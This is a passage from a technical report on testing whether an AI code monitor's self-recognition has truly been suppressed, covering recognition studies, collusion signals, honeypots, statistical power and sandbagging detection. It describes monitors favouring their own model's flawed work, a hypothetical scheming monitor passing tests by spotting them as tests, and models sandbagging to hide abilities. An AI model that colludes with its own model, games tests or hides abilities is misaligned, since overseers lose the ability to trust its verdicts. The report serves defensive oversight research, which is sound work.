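St. Amand and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these choices so far. They collected answers to 250 prompts in four domains (summarising, open conversation, sensitive questions and coding) and tested 21 models from seven providers, 13 of them in every format. Accuracy varied with every choice, and no model performed consistently across them. Models typically scored higher on pairs than on single texts, but their scores on pairs also varied more, and some were far below chance. Claude Opus 4.1 did well on single texts in every domain except coding, where its score was much lower.

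Much of the spread comes from models claiming whichever text looks better as their own. The researchers gave models the same pairs under nearly identical prompts, asking once which answer was their own and once which was of higher quality. How often a model preferred its own text accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how often it recognised it (R² of 0.61 to 0.89), depending on the domain. At the top of that range, the two questions were almost interchangeable. When models judged single texts instead of pairs, R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.75, though those scores varied less to begin with.

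A monitor's tendency to pick the better code as its own distorts the baseline in either direction. A strong monitor compared with weaker models will seem to recognise its own code when it is only choosing the better code. A weak monitor compared with stronger models will score below 50%, and its developer may conclude that there is no self-recognition to remove. Retraining that changes which code the monitor prefers would also change its recognition score, even if its ability to recognise its own code stayed the same.

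One solution is to compare models of equal ability. St. Amand and colleagues used Elo scores, which are calculated from people's votes between pairs of answers, to estimate how accurately each model would recognize its own text against that of a competitor with the same score. When the pairs were shown in a user's message, 21 of 23 model configurations scored above 50%, 17 of them by more than sampling error would explain, and the average was 60%. With single texts, the average was 54%. Some recognition therefore remains when general ability is equal, but it is modest. However, an Elo score is only a rough guide to quality on a particular task, and when the researchers kept only pairs of models within 20 points of each other, too few cases remained for a firm conclusion.

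A developer can make a closer comparison with matched items. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes this for self-preference: it compares how strongly a judge favours its own wrong answers with how strongly it favours the wrong answers of a similarly capable model. The excess is the bias. For recognition, the developer would compare how often the monitor claims its own flawed code with how often it claims equally flawed code by a comparable author. With pairs, an outside judge or a set of tests can first decide which answer is better. Then

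quality-balanced accuracy = ½ × [accuracy when own text is better + accuracy when own text is worse]

A monitor that always claims the better text as its own scores 50% if its own text is better in half the pairs and worse in the other half. A score reliably above 50% must come from something other than quality, though that could be length rather than self-recognition.

### What recognition training changes

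St. Amand and colleagues also trained three smaller models to recognise their own text and tested them in formats not used in training. The gains transferred unevenly. After training on conversational text, Qwen 3.0 30B gained 13 to 56 percentage points in the untrained formats and Llama 3.1 8B gained 4 to 13, while GPT-OSS 20B hardly changed. After pairwise training on one of the three non-coding domains, Qwen gained an average of 33 points on coding, Llama gained nothing and GPT-OSS lost 11.

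When comparing pairs of texts, the trained models also rated their own as better more often, by a median of 25 points. The researchers used these models as judges in AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge ranks models' answers to 805 instructions. After training on conversational pairs, GPT-OSS ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 0.45 places higher. Llama ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions.

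To test whether the judges were responding to authorship or had merely become more sensitive to style, the researchers trained GPT-OSS to claim Qwen's text as its own. GPT-OSS then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained to claim text by a larger version of GPT-OSS, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. Both judges thus shifted towards the text they had learned to claim. This is some evidence that recognition causes favouritism, which would make suppressing recognition worthwhile. A simpler explanation is that the training taught a model to pick texts of a certain style in answer to one question, and it may have kept picking them when the question changed. The effect was largest when the training closely resembled the judging task, which is consistent with this explanation.

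### Why the studies disagree

Davidson and colleagues asked ten models to write questions whose answers would reveal their author, had all ten answer them, and then had each model look for its own answers. They found no consistent self-recognition. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time, and most models ranked the competitors in a similar order. The models gave much the same ranking when asked which answer they preferred instead of which they had written. Where a model did recognise itself, a verbal habit often helped. With answer length limited, Opus was right 82% of the time when there was an opening pleasantry and 62% when there was neither a pleasantry nor a refusal.

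Bai and colleagues gave models a harder task, naming the exact author of a text from a list of ten. Accuracy was between 10 and 11%, compared with 10% for random guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the collection. The models seem to have associated good writing with famous names, which is another form of the quality confound.

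Panickssery and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, but the other summaries came only from humans and two weaker models. Differences between the tests explain most of the conflict. A strong model does well when it compares its own text with a human's or a weaker model's, but models do badly when they must name one author out of ten or when the competing models are stronger.

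The age of the models accounts for some of the rest. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave recent models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which lab's model had written it, without providing a list of labs. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right lab for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Accuracy was at most 35% for the other eight labs, and texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 were usually mistaken for Claude's. Naming a lab is easier than naming an exact version, but it may be all that matters for a monitor that reviews its own model's work. The near-chance result from 2025 therefore doesn't indicate how well current frontier models would do.

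Barkhordar and Thapa's weak results on code are almost as recent. Their judges were mostly small or fast models that saw short Python functions and had to answer with one word. Desai and colleagues found in a related task that asking for a list of observations, quotations and reasons before the answer could raise accuracy by more than 10 points. No published test seems to have combined the newest models, this kind of prompt and realistic code changes. Until one does, a developer should assume that a one-word test underestimates the monitor's self-recognition, and should also run a test that lets it reason at length.

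### The before-and-after comparison

Retraining can lower a recognition score for reasons unrelated to recognition, so the treated monitor needs to be compared with three other models. The first is an untreated copy that takes every test twice, which shows how much scores drift between sessions. The second is a copy that receives the same amount of training on something unrelated. Panickssery and colleagues used similar comparisons. Besides training on authorship, they trained some copies to judge texts by length, number of vowels or readability, and others to answer at random or always give the same answer. The third is a model that never had the ability. The table gives made-up scores for the refund monitor, which was retrained to say "I cannot tell". Each cell shows the percentage correct before and after, scored from probabilities, and 50 is chance.

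| Model | "Did you write this?" (one text) | "Which of these is yours?" (pairs, not in training) | Telling two other models apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated monitor | 70 → 50 | 78 → 66 | 80 → 79 |
| Untreated copy | 70 → 70 | 78 → 77 | 80 → 80 |
| Copy with unrelated training | 70 → 67 | 78 → 74 | 80 → 78 |
| Model without the ability | 50 → 51 | 52 → 52 | 64 → 64 |

The effect of the suppression is the treated monitor's change minus the change that comes from training in general:

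effect = (after − before) for the treated monitor − (after − before) for the copy with unrelated training

For single texts this is −20 − (−3), or −17 points. For pairs it is −12 − (−4), or −8 points, and the monitor still picks its own text 66% of the time. The retraining has mainly changed how the monitor answers the question it was trained on.

The monitor's base version, before chat training, or a very small model could serve as the comparison model that lacks self-recognition. Ackerman and Panickssery's base model scored 48.5 to 50.3% on single texts, while the chat version scored 52 to 66%. G. and Lindsey found that models of about 2 billion parameters showed almost no drop in entropy on their own text. Neither kind of model could do a monitor's job, so their scores cannot serve as a target for the treated monitor, but they can help check the test. If a model that cannot recognise the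 author still scores well above or below 50% on the monitor's pairs, then length, quality or a leaked label is affecting the result.

The last column is a control skill, an ability close to self-recognition that the intervention should leave alone. Telling two other models apart uses the same ability to recognize style but doesn't involve the monitor's own work. The developer should check that the monitor has this skill before the intervention. On two of the pairs of authors that Barkhordar and Thapa tried, every judge scored below chance, because judges that could tell the two styles apart attributed each to the wrong author. Finding flaws in code and choosing the better of two answers are further controls, and a monitor needs both skills for its job.

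Both measurements must use the same texts. Retraining changes how a model writes, and a few of Panickssery and colleagues' trained models produced summaries made up only of the characters "1" and "2". Fresh samples from the treated monitor would therefore make a different and possibly much easier test. In deployment the monitor reads the worker's output, so the developer should take the texts from the worker and save them before the intervention.

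The number of test pairs determines how precisely the developer can measure recognition. With 200 independent pairs, a monitor that scores 50%, which is chance, could have a true accuracy from about 43 to 57%. With 1,000 pairs, the range is about 47 to 53%. The developer should decide in advance how much remaining recognition would be tolerable and collect enough pairs to rule out more than that.

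### Reading the result

Four explanations of a treated monitor's scores lead to different patterns.

| Explanation | Format used in training | Other formats | Control skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Falls to chance | Fall to chance | Hold |
| Concealment | Falls to chance | Above chance in at least one, unless the tests miss it | Hold |
| General damage | Falls | Fall | Fall too |
| No ability at the start | At chance both times | At chance both times | Hold |

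General damage is the easiest to detect, because the monitor also gets worse at telling other authors apart or at finding flaws. The copy with unrelated training helps to show whether the suppression itself caused the damage or any retraining of that length would have. If the monitor showed no recognition at the start, its later failure to show any is not evidence of removal, and the developer should try stronger prompts and other formats before concluding that it lacks the ability. Removal and thorough concealment can produce identical rows. A score reliably below chance would suggest that the monitor can still recognize its own writing, provided that quality and length don't explain the score, but careful or lucky concealment would not push the score below chance.

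A fall to chance in one format supports only the self-report claim, that the monitor no longer says it recognises its own text. Even without the intervention, Gemini 2.5 Pro would come close to passing a single-text test. The models that Zhou and colleagues studied also did no better than chance on single texts, yet their activations still separated their own writing from other authors'. St. Amand and colleagues trained models to recognise their own text, and the gains spread to other formats for Qwen but hardly at all for GPT-OSS. They did not train any model to stop recognising its text, so their results don't show whether suppression in one format would spread to the rest.

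Third-person questions are the easiest recognition tests to overlook. Retraining a monitor on "Did you write this?" does not train it to stop recognizing the style of its lab's models. If a treated Claude monitor still attributes nearly every Anthropic text to Anthropic and still identifies itself as Claude, it can infer which code is its own. "Which lab's model wrote this?" therefore counts as a recognition test whenever the monitor's own model is one of the authors, and as a test of control skills only when it is not.

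## Testing verdicts with planted wrongdoing, collusion signals and honeypots

The verdict claim is that the monitor's decisions no longer depend on who wrote the work. Recognition scores are not enough to establish this, so the developer has to give the monitor work with known faults and count what it flags.

### The four-cell design

The test needs harmful work by the monitor's own model, harmful work by another author, and harmless work by each. The harmful items are used to measure the authorship gap. The harmless items are needed because a monitor that flagged everything would show no gap but would be useless. The table continues the refund case with invented flag rates, based on 400 items per cell.

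| Items | Before treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, own model | 60% | 79% |
| Harmful, another author | 85% | 80% |
| Authorship gap | 25 points | 1 point |
| Harmless, own model | 4% | 9% |
| Harmless, another author | 7% | 9% |

Before treatment, the monitor flagged less of its own model's work whether the work was harmful or not, which is what happens when a monitor requires more evidence to flag familiar code. After treatment, it seems to apply the same standard to all authors, but it misses 20% of other authors' flaws, up from 15%, and raises more false alarms. The copy with unrelated training should go through the same four cells, since any retraining might have had these side effects.

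The harmful items have to match across authors, and a developer can do this in two ways. The first is to take sound code for the same task from both authors and delete the same check from each. If the monitor often misses absent refund checks, both flag rates fall, so a gap between them must come from the style, length or authorship of the surrounding code. The drawback is that neither author wrote the flaw. The second way is to have each model write flawed code itself. Khullar and colleagues did this by placing comments that asked for insecure practices in a code repository, then keeping only the patches that complied. However, this gives each model a different set of flaws, and one set may be easier to spot. Running both versions is worthwhile because a gap that appears only with self-written flaws suggests a difference in the flaws.

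### Synthetic attacks, chosen signals and honeypots

The attacks described so far are all synthetic, meaning that the tester writes them or orders them in bulk. Synthetic attacks are the best way to measure a small gap because the tester knows the right verdict for each one and can produce thousands. But the monitor may behave differently on test material than on work it judges to be real.

A tester-chosen collusion signal is a cue indicating to the monitor that the work comes from its own model, or from a partner that expects leniency. The cue can be a plain statement of authorship, the position of the work in the conversation, or an arbitrary mark whose meaning the tester has given the monitor. The tester adds it to one of two otherwise identical copies of an item, so a difference in the verdicts cannot come from the quality of the work. The test measures how readily the monitor favours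 its own model's work when the cue identifies it, not whether the monitor could identify that work unaided.

Anthropic describes a test of this type in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Claude models often grade transcripts of other Claude models, and the company tested whether they were lenient when doing so. It gave the graders synthetic transcripts of a weaker model at work, some of which included an unacceptable action such as misleading the user or escalating its own permissions. Each prompt attributed the transcript either to Claude or to another company's frontier model. A small model that was not among the graders had actually produced all the transcripts, so the graders' ability to recognise their own text did not affect their verdicts.

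Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's, especially when reminded that it was Claude. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 again lists a self-preference evaluation, under the reliability of its alignment assessment.

An average rating shift of 0.2 points suggests little everyday bias. It is weaker evidence against rare collusion, because the average would be the same if one transcript in fifty shifted by the full ten points and the rest did not change. A null result also applies only to the signal tested. Khullar and colleagues found that stating who wrote the work barely changed monitors' ratings, although the ratings did change with where the work appeared in the conversation.

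A positive result matters for a treated monitor even if the authorship gap has closed. Suppose the refund monitor is even-handed on unlabelled code but still lenient towards code labelled as its own model's. Its fairness then depends entirely on its self-recognition staying suppressed, and an author's name in a commit message could be enough to make it lenient again.

A honeypot is planted wrongdoing made to look like ordinary work. The developer slips it into the monitor's normal stream of reviews, so a miss is direct evidence of failure in use. Good honeypots take a lot of work, since each needs a believable task and history, and the developer must make sure that the planted change never reaches the live system, whatever the verdict. A test may contain only dozens of them, compared with thousands of cases in a synthetic test. A pass is weak evidence if the monitor detected the test. To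 tell whether authorship caused a miss, the developer needs the same honeypot in two versions, one in each author's code.

### Why a fixed test set can miss the bias

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models as monitors on coding and computer-use tasks, and their results depended heavily on where the actions being rated came from. In the baseline format, the monitor saw an action in a user message in a new conversation. In the other formats, the action appeared in the model's own turn, and the model rated it in the same reply or the next one. The researchers separately varied whether the action was on-policy, meaning that the model had just generated it, or a fixed example from another model or a human.

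The bias was strongest for on-policy actions. It weakened or disappeared in most settings when the same formats contained another author's work, so the format alone could not explain it. In one setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a malicious instruction. Telling the monitor who had written a patch had little effect. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale, whichever author was named.

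In one of the coding tests, the researchers could check each patch objectively by running the project's own tests. They measured the monitors with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a better rating than a randomly chosen broken one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Monitors scored 0.99 when they rated their own patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when they rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when they rated it in the same reply. A monitor that scores 0.99 puts about one pair in a hundred in the wrong order, while one that scores 0.89 does so for about eleven.

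With patches from a different model, both formats scored 0.99. A developer who relied on such a fixed set would expect one error in a hundred but get eleven in use. A stricter threshold would not fix this, because the monitor inflated its ratings of broken patches more than its ratings of working ones, which moved some broken patches above working ones. If it had raised all its ratings by the same amount, the order of the patches, and therefore the AUROC, would not have changed.

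Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as the model's own action. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting the model reason more did not consistently help.

Fixed items can even suggest a bias in the wrong direction. When the researchers presented fixed essays to the ten models as their own work, seven rated the essays as more harmful on average. A developer who ran only that test might conclude that most of these models judge their own work too harshly.

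None of this shows that the refund monitor would be lenient. A second copy that reads a code change in a new conversation matches the baseline condition, in which monitors scored 0.99 even on their own patches. Khullar and colleagues point out that moving the action to a new conversation easily avoids the failure. They used short, simple tasks, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a long working session.

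The test should match how the monitor is actually used. If the monitor reviews its own actions within one conversation, the developer has to let it act first and then ask for a verdict, since ready-made items would hide the problem. If a separate copy does the reviewing, the developer can use saved work from the current worker model, as long as it is presented in the same format as in deployment and replaced when the worker changes.

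The monitors in this study were very unlikely to be scheming, so a monitor's leniency towards its own work is weak evidence of hidden aims.

### Separating recognition from shared blind spots

A monitor may pass its own model's flawed work because it cannot tell that the work is flawed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* examines how much reported self-preference comes from this inability. Earlier studies counted how often a judge chose its own wrong answer over a better one. But the judge had already answered these questions wrong, so it may be guessing, and a guessing judge will often pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it.

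The study therefore replaces the judge's own wrong answer with another model's and leaves the rest of the comparison unchanged:

excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks the other model's wrong answer)

Across 37,448 comparisons, the replacement accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answers to reading questions 33.5% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers even more often, so its excess was −7.6 points. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from Alibaba, chose its own wrong answers 62% of the time in a general knowledge test and had an excess of 19.3 points. On short programming problems, seven of eleven models had an excess too large to be explained by chance, the largest being 10.3 points. Some models therefore still show self-preference after the correction, and larger models are more likely to show it.

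Two answers can be wrong for different reasons, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent, though less precise, which makes it less likely that the remaining excess is simply agreement with the content. The test is also harder to run on strong models because they make few mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B got only 20 problems wrong in the mathematics set, and a current frontier monitor would get fewer, so a developer will need harder tasks or planted flaws.

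For a monitor that scores one piece of work at a time, the developer can add a second judge. It should be about as capable as the monitor and come from a developer whose models wrote neither set of items. It reviews the same harmful work, and then

adjusted gap = monitor's gap − second judge's gap

Before treatment, the refund monitor flagged 60% of its own model's flawed changes and 85% of the others, a gap of 25 points. If the second judge flags 81% and 82% of the same two groups, its gap is 1 point, so 24 of the monitor's 25 points are specific to the monitor. If the second judge instead flags 62% and 84%, its gap is 22 points. In that case the worker's flaws are hard for any comparable reviewer to detect, and suppressing self-recognition could remove at most 3 points. A treated monitor with a gap near 22 points would then be judging fairly, and a gap of zero would suggest that it had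 become biased against its own model.

The second judge doesn't account for blind spots specific to one family of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same one, which inflates their ratings of weaker models, especially those from their own provider. A different company's judge might catch those errors, and the adjusted gap would then be large for reasons unrelated to recognition. Planting identical flaws in both authors' code helps separate the two causes, because a blind spot for one kind of flaw applies equally to both. If the adjusted gap is 24 points on self-written flaws and close to zero on identical ones, a blind spot is the more likely cause.

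Models from different companies may also be coming to share more blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. Sharing more of the monitor's blind spots makes an outside model a better control in the experiment but a worse replacement for the monitor.

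### How many cases the developer needs

After treatment, the refund monitor flags 79% of its own model's harmful changes and 80% of the others. With *n* items per cell and flag rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n} = √[(0.1659 + 0.16) / 400] ≈ 0.0285

The 95% interval is ±1.96 standard errors, or about ±5.6 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from −4.6 to 6.6 points. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so narrowing it to ±2 points would require (1.96 / 0.02)² × 0.3259, or about 3,130 items per cell.

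Matched pairs can reduce that number. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating differences question by question, which removes the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others. If the monitor's verdicts on the two versions of a task correlate at 0.5, 400 pairs give an interval of about ±4 points, and narrowing it to ±2 points takes about 1,570 pairs.

Near-duplicate items widen the confidence interval. A developer might make 400 items by writing four variants of each of 100 tasks. With *m* variants per task and a correlation of *ρ* between verdicts on them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For *m* = 4 and *ρ* = 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so the 400 items give only as much precision as 160 independent ones, and an unpaired interval widens from ±5.6 to about ±8.8 points. Running the monitor several times on the same item creates the same problem. *evalci*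 (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, adjusts the standard error for such clusters. It also corrects for the number of comparisons, because a developer who tests twenty kinds of flaw separately should expect about one significant gap by chance.

The 1-point gap in the refund case is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the monitor is fair. Suppose its true flag rates were 75% for its own model and 80% for others. With 400 items per cell, a standard test would detect that 5-point gap only about 40% of the time, and a smaller test would miss it more often. If "no significant difference" counted as a pass, a developer could pass by testing fewer items. Detecting the 5-point gap 80% of the time takes about 1,090 items per cell.

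An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The developer chooses the largest tolerable gap before testing, then has to show that the true gap is smaller. A margin of 3 points, for example, means accepting that up to 30 more of every 1,000 harmful changes get through when the monitor's own model wrote them. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a gap above +3 and one against a gap below −3. The monitor passes both if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between those limits. With 400 items per cell, the interval runs from −3.7 to 5.7, so the refund monitor fails. With 3,130 items per cell and the same flag rates, the interval runs from −0.7 to 2.7, so it passes.

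An average can still hide rare collusion. A monitor that deliberately let through one in a hundred of its own model's harmful changes would add at most a point to the gap. For rare events, the developer can count trials in which collusion never occurred. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the rule of three:

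upper 95% limit on p ≈ 3 / n

Finding no collusion in 300 independent trials puts the collusion rate below about 1%, which still allows up to 100 cases in 10,000 harmful changes. The refund monitor also misses a fifth of flaws through ordinary error, so a miss alone does not establish collusion. One solution is to use wrongdoing so blatant that an honest monitor would almost always flag it, and to treat every pass as suspect. The 1% limit then applies only to blatant wrongdoing under test conditions, and the test could miss a monitor that colludes only over subtle flaws.

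### Keeping cases out of training

If the developer trained the monitor on verdicts, its performance on the same kind of case shows mainly that it learned what it was trained to do. Rivera and colleagues corrected one known failure in colluding monitors. The monitors then missed only 1 to 2% of cases of that kind, but under three of the four correction methods they still missed 14 to 20% of cases the training had not covered. Some of those misses may have been ordinary error, because the original models had missed 18 to 25% of the same cases before anyone taught them to collude. Even so, a developer who tested only the known failure would have reported a miss rate about a tenth of the rate on the untrained cases.

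The developer should hold out whole kinds of flaw, such as leaked passwords or disabled logging, and not just individual items. If the refund monitor trained on missing payment checks, another missing payment check with new variable names is practically a training example. The developer should also hold out some prompt formats and at least one other author. The untreated monitor has to review the held-out cases too, because its ordinary miss rate may differ between kinds of flaw.

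Held-out cases also become less useful as evidence when they are tested repeatedly. A developer who adjusts the treatment each time the monitor fails, and keeps the version that passes, has selected for passing that test, even if none of its items ever entered the training data. A final set of cases should stay unopened until the developer has stopped changing the monitor.

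## How a scheming monitor could pass these tests, and what would expose it

Keeping the final cases sealed stops the developer from fitting the monitor to them. It does little against a scheming monitor, which can pass a case it has never seen if it can tell that the case is a test. No published study appears to have found a monitor doing this with its own model's work, so the threat is still hypothetical, but it means that passing the test doesn't prove self-recognition has been removed.

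Authorship questions are the tests most vulnerable to sandbagging. The treated refund monitor scored 50% on single texts, but it could have done so while hiding an intact ability to recognize its own writing.

A caught honeypot is good evidence about real wrongdoing only if the monitor treats the two alike. Let *a* be the share of harmful changes that the monitor takes for tests. Then

flag rate = a × (flag rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (flag rate when it does not)

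Suppose the monitor flags 80% of harmful changes made by its own model when it suspects a test and 50% otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90% of honeypots, it flags 77% of all honeypots. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real cases, it flags 51.5% of all real cases.

A small authorship gap in these tests is not reassuring if the monitor excuses its own model's work only when it expects no one to check. More test cases would not help, because they would only measure the monitor's behaviour under test more precisely.

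### The sandbagging game

The best evidence on whether auditors can find an ability that a model is holding back comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, and a second team, which did not know how the first had trained them, tried to work out which models were sandbagging.

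Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. Their higher scores with the password showed that they still had the ability. Baobab, Maple and Yew were honest, although Baobab and Maple had harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-explanation. The tasks covered reasoning, coding, science questions, hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe. For comparison, the auditors had a small model they knew was honest.

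In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and no more than 50% to each honest model, and to support their accusations with clear evidence.

| Model | Truth | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, without training access | With training access |
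|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin flips would have averaged 2.5 correct. Even the auditors' success with Oak was partly luck, since they were most suspicious of its reasoning score, which was genuine. The probabilities they stated are probably too extreme, because the rules rewarded confident answers.

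Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, did worst. The auditors found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts and concluded that it was the only model fit to deploy. They distrusted Yew, a copy of the honest comparison model padded with layers that did nothing, because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% as looking deliberately chosen. Changing the prompt often raised honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers', and attempts to make the models incriminate themselves did not separate the two groups. In an earlier trial with simpler models, transcripts exposed one of two sandbaggers and prompting raised some suspicion of the other, without a false accusation. Black-box methods may therefore catch crude sandbagging.

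Probes did better. The auditors trained them to distinguish a model's activations when it played an honest character from its activations when it played a dishonest one. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, but the auditors did not trust them enough to act on the result. They had some reason for doubt, because the probes also responded to Baobab's habit of using double negatives. The probes did not work at all on Oak, whose deception scores did not rise even when the auditors instructed it to underperform.

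Training was the most effective method. The auditors trained a model repeatedly on a single correct answer to one of the test questions, then looked for a jump in its score. Cedar's scores rose roughly in line with how much it had been hiding. The auditors ran out of time to try this with Oak on the hacking exercises, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. That would have overstated how much Oak was hiding, because the password raised its score by only 13 points. Training on a different task uncovered Cedar's ability but not Oak's.

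However, honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the auditors still suspected it. The comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training for getting a model's full performance, but are less confident that it can identify sandbaggers. If a monitor's score on a recognition test jumps after training, the training may have uncovered an old ability or taught a new one.

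The rules forbade these auditors to work out which original models they were examining, but the refund developer knows that the monitor scored 78% on pairs before the treatment. This rules out the mistake the auditors made with Yew, but the developer still cannot tell from it why the score fell.

The game's results may not carry over to a real scheming monitor. The game included only one team of auditors and ten models, counting the trial. Both final sandbaggers came from the same base model, and their creators had trained them directly to underperform. A model that had to reason about when to underperform might leave more evidence, or might resist the training that exposed Cedar. The tasks also had clear right answers, as authorship questions do. A monitor's judgement that a change is risky often has no clear right answer, so the game is a better guide to recognition tests than to tests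 of a monitor's verdicts.

### Confessions and scores below chance

The most direct test is to ask the monitor whether it is hiding anything. A denial is worthless if the monitor is scheming, and an admission can also be wrong. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B, which Cedar and Oak were made from, falsely answered yes to 3 of them, and a smaller Llama model did so for 6. Three other ordinary models made no false admissions, so how reliable an admission is depends on the model.

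Psychologists have a better test for people who feign an impairment. Someone who cannot tell two options apart will be right about half the time. Someone who is right much less often must know the answers and be avoiding them. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who appeared to have an intellectual disability. Asked which of two small sets of coins was worth more, he chose the wrong set in more than ten successive trials. The chance of ten wrong guesses in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

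For a longer test, the binomial distribution gives the probability of a low score by guessing. For 100 two-way choices it is

P(38 or fewer correct) = Σ C(100, k) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0105

with the sum running from *k* = 0 to 38 and C(100, k) counting the ways to get *k* answers right. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, calculated limits of this kind for hearing tests with up to 100 trials. A treated monitor that picks its own model's code from only 38 of 100 pairs has therefore probably kept some ability to recognise it.

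The calculation assumes that someone without the knowledge has no reason to prefer the wrong answer. This is reasonable for coins, but the developer has to balance pairs of texts for quality and length first. Running more tests also makes it more likely that one score will be low by chance. If the developer tries 20 independent formats of 100 pairs each, a monitor that guesses has about a 19% chance of scoring 38 or lower in at least one.

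A careful faker can defeat the test by answering at random. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) note in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that a substantial proportion of people who feign an impairment answer this way. They examined a runs test, which checks whether the order of the answers looks random. A runs test would be of little use for a monitor that answers each question in a separate conversation, because the monitor would have no memory of earlier answers that could produce a pattern.

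A language model can underperform deliberately without scoring below chance, even if it isn't faking carefully. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested small models instructed to underperform, and none of the 12 combinations tested scored significantly below chance. Its successor study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), describes how one model, Llama-3-8B, followed the instruction mainly by favouring a particular answer position. A developer who shows every pair in both orders should therefore also record how often the monitor picks the first option. A new preference for one position after treatment is a reason to look further, though many honest models also have such a preference.

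Some clinical tests add a second threshold, set above chance. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes a memory test with 50 two-way choices in which a score of 45 or lower can raise suspicion, although guessing would give about 25. The test looks difficult, but people with real impairments can usually pass it. A monitor's equivalent would be an authorship task that a much weaker model can pass, such as telling the worker's code from a beginner's. If the treated monitor scores 50% on that task, it is either deliberately underperforming or has lost more than self-recognition.

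### Noise injection

Noise injection means making small random changes to a model's weights and checking whether its score rises. Random changes normally make a model worse, but if the model is suppressing an ability, they may disrupt the suppression before they damage the ability.

Early results from adding noise to models were encouraging. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that noise improved the scores of models instructed to underperform and of models that underperformed unless given a password. In 61 to 100% of trials, depending on the model, a single random injection of noise produced a larger relative improvement in the instructed model than any seen in the same model working normally.

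After the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method on Cedar and Oak. For each task, they divided the best score under noise by the score without it. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they were performing at full ability. For models instructed to sandbag, it was about 2. The difference between 1.09 and 1.04 was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger, and the researchers already knew which models were which.

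Choosing the best of many noisy scores also makes recognition appear to improve when it hasn't. A monitor that guesses on 100 pairs will score about 59% on the best of 20 independent runs, nearly 1.2 times the 50% expected by chance. The developer should choose the noise level on one set of pairs, measure recognition on another, and do the same for the comparison models. If the rise remains after this check, it would be strong evidence of concealment. Because the results on Cedar and Oak were weak, the absence of a rise would be poor evidence of removal.

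### Whether the monitor can tell that it is under test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers measure it in three ways, which often disagree: they check whether the model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, check whether the model mentions a test, and steer the activations to see whether its behaviour changes.

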